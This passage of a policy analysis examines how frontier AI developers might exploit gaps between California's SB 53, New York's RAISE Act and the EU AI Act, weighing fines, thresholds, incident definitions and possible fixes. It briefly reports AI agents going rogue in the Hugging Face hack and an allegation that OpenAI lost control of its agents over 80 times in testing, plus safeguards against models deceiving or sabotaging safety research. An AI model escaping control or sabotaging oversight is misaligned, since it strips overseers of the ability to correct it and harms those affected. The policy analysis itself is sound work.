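The case shows that states can remove an opportunity for regulatory arbitrage without making anyone disclose more. Suppose a laboratory has spent $300 million training frontier models and earns $50 million a year. Under the June bill, it would have had to publish a safety protocol that California did not require, so it might have considered blocking New York users. Under the amended Act, it has no reason to block them, because neither state requires a safety framework from it. New Yorkers still go without the protocol, as they would have if the laboratory had avoided the law, and the laboratory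 does not have to change anything.

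## What the cases share, and whether the risk is overstated

New York's rewritten law narrowed the gap with California mainly by lowering New York's own demands. Most of the other gaps are still open, but in none of the nine cases does the public evidence show that a developer used one because the disclosure rules differed. These are the short answers to the five questions for testing an alleged case of arbitrage:

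| Case | Is there a gap? | Could a developer use it? | Did one behave that way? | Was the difference in rules the cause? | Did anyone learn less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue below $500 million | Yes | Yes, but refusing revenue is expensive | Safe Superintelligence had no product in July 2026 | No; its business plan came first | Perhaps, if it has trained a frontier model |
| GPT-5's training compute | Yes | Yes | Probably | Very unlikely | No; OpenAI published a system card |
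| Clustering below the compute thresholds | Yes | Yes | Too few models to tell | Unknown | Unknown |
| Late or missing EU releases | Yes | Yes, at the cost of EU sales | Yes, for 11% of releases studied | Mainly data protection law, not the AI Act | Little sign of it |
| Licences that exclude the EU | Yes | Yes, if it earns little from EU users | Meta and Tencent | Probably not for Meta; unknown for Tencent | Unclear |
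| Models kept for internal use | Yes in the states; disputed in the EU | Yes, at the cost of sales | Yes, including Anthropic's Model 2 | No sign of it | Yes, the public |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes, by reading a definition narrowly | No known case | Unknown | Possibly |
| Leaving New York's reach | Yes | Only by giving up users there | No known case | Does not arise | No |
| Rewriting of the RAISE Act | Yes, until the rewrite closed most of it | Companies lobbied instead | Yes, they lobbied | Partly | Yes against the June 2025 bill; no against having no law |

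### How the gaps work and who would notice

The cases depend on which companies a law covers (the revenue test), which models it covers (the compute thresholds), where it applies (EU releases, licences and New York) and which events trigger a duty (internal use and incident reporting). The rewrite of the RAISE Act changed both the test for companies and the list of incidents.

Outsiders would notice some of these moves almost at once. Customers in Paris can see that a product is missing, users in New York would notice if a developer blocked them, and anyone can read a licence. Revenue and training compute are harder for outsiders to track, and a company can decide quickly and privately with its lawyers that an incident falls outside a definition.

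How much we can infer from the lack of known cases therefore depends on the gap. The lack is good evidence that no major developer has left New York to avoid the RAISE Act, but very little evidence about whether a developer has read an incident definition too narrowly, because we would expect to find no cases whether or not that had happened.

### What a developer gains and loses

The secrecy and freedom from commitments that a developer gains by avoiding these laws have no obvious price, but the fines set a rough upper limit on what it would pay for them. A company that cared only about money would not spend more on a lawful way around a rule than it expected to pay for breaking it.

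| Regime | Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of $10 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| New York and Illinois | $3 million per repeat violation | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| EU | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | At least 3% | 3%, or $300 million |

For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum penalty is 300 times California's for a single violation. The total in California would depend on how a court counted violations. If the company released ten frontier models without transparency reports and the court counted each as one violation, it would face at most $10 million, or 0.1% of its revenue.

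Leaving a state costs far more than that. A developer with $2 billion in national sales would lose about $160 million a year by blocking New York. Fines would reach the same amount only if it committed 54 violations a year, with a fine of $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others.

European fines are large enough to matter more. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a fifth of it from the EU, would lose $2 billion a year by leaving, over six times the maximum fine of $300 million. If only 2% of its revenue came from the EU, it would lose $200 million, which is less than the maximum fine. Leaving costs less than the expected fine only if the EU provides under 3% of revenue when the full fine is certain, or under 0.3% when the company thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of paying it. Complying would still usually cost less than leaving or paying the fine.

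The cost of keeping a model below the compute threshold is harder to estimate. If a run of 10^26 operations costs $139 million, stopping at 9 × 10^25 instead of 1.2 × 10^26 would save about $42 million. If the weaker model reduced a company's $10 billion in sales by 1%, the company would lose $100 million in sales and be about $58 million worse off after the training savings. But a developer that found a more efficient training method might lose nothing by staying below the threshold.

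A few other moves take almost no money or effort, such as postponing a payment until January, calling a customer programme an evaluation or delaying a decision on whether an incident is reportable. These are also among the hardest for outsiders to detect.

Developers also face legal risks beyond the frontier laws, however. In its November suit over the Hugging Face hack, California is asking a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from its allegedly risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Those profits could far exceed $1 million.

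The suit was brought under California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which have no compute or revenue threshold. A developer that arranges its business to stay outside SB 53 could still face a similar claim. In an August letter, State Attorneys General (2026) also warned OpenAI that it may have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes.

### An alleged violation of SB 53

Arbitrage is lawful by definition, so an accusation that a developer broke the law is not an accusation of arbitrage. The best-documented accusation under SB 53 concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the dispute.

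OpenAI had rated the model "high" risk for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, the first of its models to reach that level. The framework called for extra safeguards on such models to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released the model without those safeguards. If true, that would violate SB 53, which requires a large developer to follow its published framework.

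OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently over long periods, and that it had found no such ability in testing. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous.

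In February, California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it is unclear whether one followed. In September, the office was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state laws more broadly, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

Neither side's account describes arbitrage. The Midas Project says OpenAI broke the law and OpenAI says it complied, but in both accounts the law plainly covered OpenAI, and the company did not try to come under a lighter rule.

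The dispute does point to another way for developers to reduce their duties. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor, because a company chooses its own safety plan and can change it as needed. A developer that regrets a strict commitment can replace it with a vaguer one, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. This is much easier than moving a business or shrinking a model, and it doesn't depend on differences between regimes.

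In the November lawsuit, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes the related allegation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" on testing. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles the company out for a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. A trial may help establish how strictly courts will read a developer's safety promises.

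### Is the risk overstated?

Several people and organisations have made parts of the argument that the risk is overstated. KPMG estimated in August that only a few companies and models may meet the state thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an artificial corporate split would be easy to spot among so few companies. California's legislators found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks before SB 53 required them. Davis Wright Tremaine sees the three state laws as a de facto national standard. OpenAI uses one framework for both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice.

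Disclosure also costs little compared with training. The €400,000 that Yew and colleagues cite as a high estimate for complying with the AI Act is well under 1% of the $139 million training run above. In a 2025 letter asking Governor Newsom to spare smaller companies from compliance burdens, OpenAI wrote, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

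*More on SB 53* makes the more radical objection that the risks from frontier models are small and that SB 53 would do little to reduce them. If both claims are right, a missing report matters little. The break-ins of 2026 have made it harder to defend the claim that the risks are small.

The public can also learn about AI risks from documents unrelated to the frontier laws. For example, a company preparing to sell shares has to warn investors about serious risks. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit by four nonprofits against five AI developers, Anthropic warned in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. But a general warning to investors is a poor substitute for a particular model's test results.

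The first reply is that the laws are new, and only California's is in force. Companies have had little time to find weak points in that law, SB 53, and the way California carries it out could create new ones. Ziosi and colleagues list basic choices the state faces, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident information.

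Some of the most useful evidence is also confidential. While drafting SB 53, legislators removed assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. If a developer stopped sending thorough summaries of those assessments, only a few officials could notice.

The incident rules are the strongest part of the reply. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California concluded the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks California should have kept his broader original bill.

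The California Attorney General later alleged that OpenAI had admitted that it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The state's first annual summary could correctly omit all of these events if none fits the legal definition. The Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and heavily summarised accounts, while OpenAI describes its response to the hack as extensive and transparent.

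The definition excluded those events from the start, so developers did not have to exploit any difference between regimes for them to go unreported. The episode is therefore weak evidence of arbitrage, but it shows how much a developer could keep from regulators by convincing itself that a borderline event also falls outside the definition.

The number of covered developers should also grow. Epoch AI projected more than 200 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2030, and some of their developers will have less revenue and reputation to lose than today's leaders.

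The sceptics seem right about relocation and leaving large markets, which are expensive, conspicuous and mostly useless. They are less convincing about cheap, hidden moves. The small number of companies is not very reassuring either. Brookings estimated that SB 53 covers five to eight, so if a single developer withheld its evidence, regulators would know much less about the frontier.

### Which fixes would close which gaps

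| Gap | Possible fix | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rich laboratories with little revenue | Add a spending test beside the revenue test | More duties for some young companies |
| No main civil penalty for smaller developers | Extend the penalty clauses, with fines scaled to revenue | Legal risk for start-ups |
| Powerful models below 10^26 operations | Let state regulators designate them, as the Commission can | Less certainty for developers; regulators need technical staff |
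| Training compute that nobody can check | Require a confidential figure for every model near or above the threshold | A little paperwork and some risk of leaks |
| Models kept for internal use | Publish redacted risk summaries after a delay | Rivals may learn about research plans |
| Incidents outside the definition | Add near misses and require monitoring | Engineers, computing power and slower research |
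| Reports that other regulators cannot see | Let California share them with other states and the AI Office | More places from which secrets could leak |

The compute figure seems to offer the most benefit for the least effort, because a developer already needs the number to tell whether the law covers it. Filing it would make it riskier for developers to give false totals and would give regulators some of the data they need to look for clustering.

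A spending test should also impose fairly low costs if legislators set the threshold high. The California State Assembly recorded that a committee first added a revenue test to SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative threshold of $1 billion in annual research spending would exempt nearly all such startups and mostly affect companies that can afford a few safety specialists.

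Monitoring is much more expensive. In August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to watch for serious incidents while they train and evaluate models. OpenAI's new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control systems company, warned that such a rule could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but he also thought the safeguards might be necessary.

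Legislators could limit that drawback by naming the events a developer must be able to detect and letting the company choose the tools, since a list of approved tools would soon be out of date. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) makes a similar point about AI rules in general. It calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

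Employees may be the only people who know that a company misread a definition on purpose or cut short a training run to avoid a threshold. New York could copy the whistleblower protections in California and Illinois. *More on SB 53* warns that California's version could let an employee facing dismissal keep the job for months by winning a court order on a weak claim. The paper proposes requiring initial evidence that the dismissal was connected to the employee's report, which seems a reasonable safeguard.

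Disclosure laws can do little about models that are unavailable in Europe while data protection law remains the main obstacle to releasing them there. The Commission also has no easy way to reach a developer whose licence excludes the EU.

Raising California's fines would make ignoring SB 53 more expensive, but it would also make lawful ways around the law more attractive. An $8 million reseller arrangement makes no sense when fines are capped at $1 million, but a developer would have reason to consider it if the cap were $50 million. Legislators who want higher fines should first close the gaps that are cheapest for developers to exploit.
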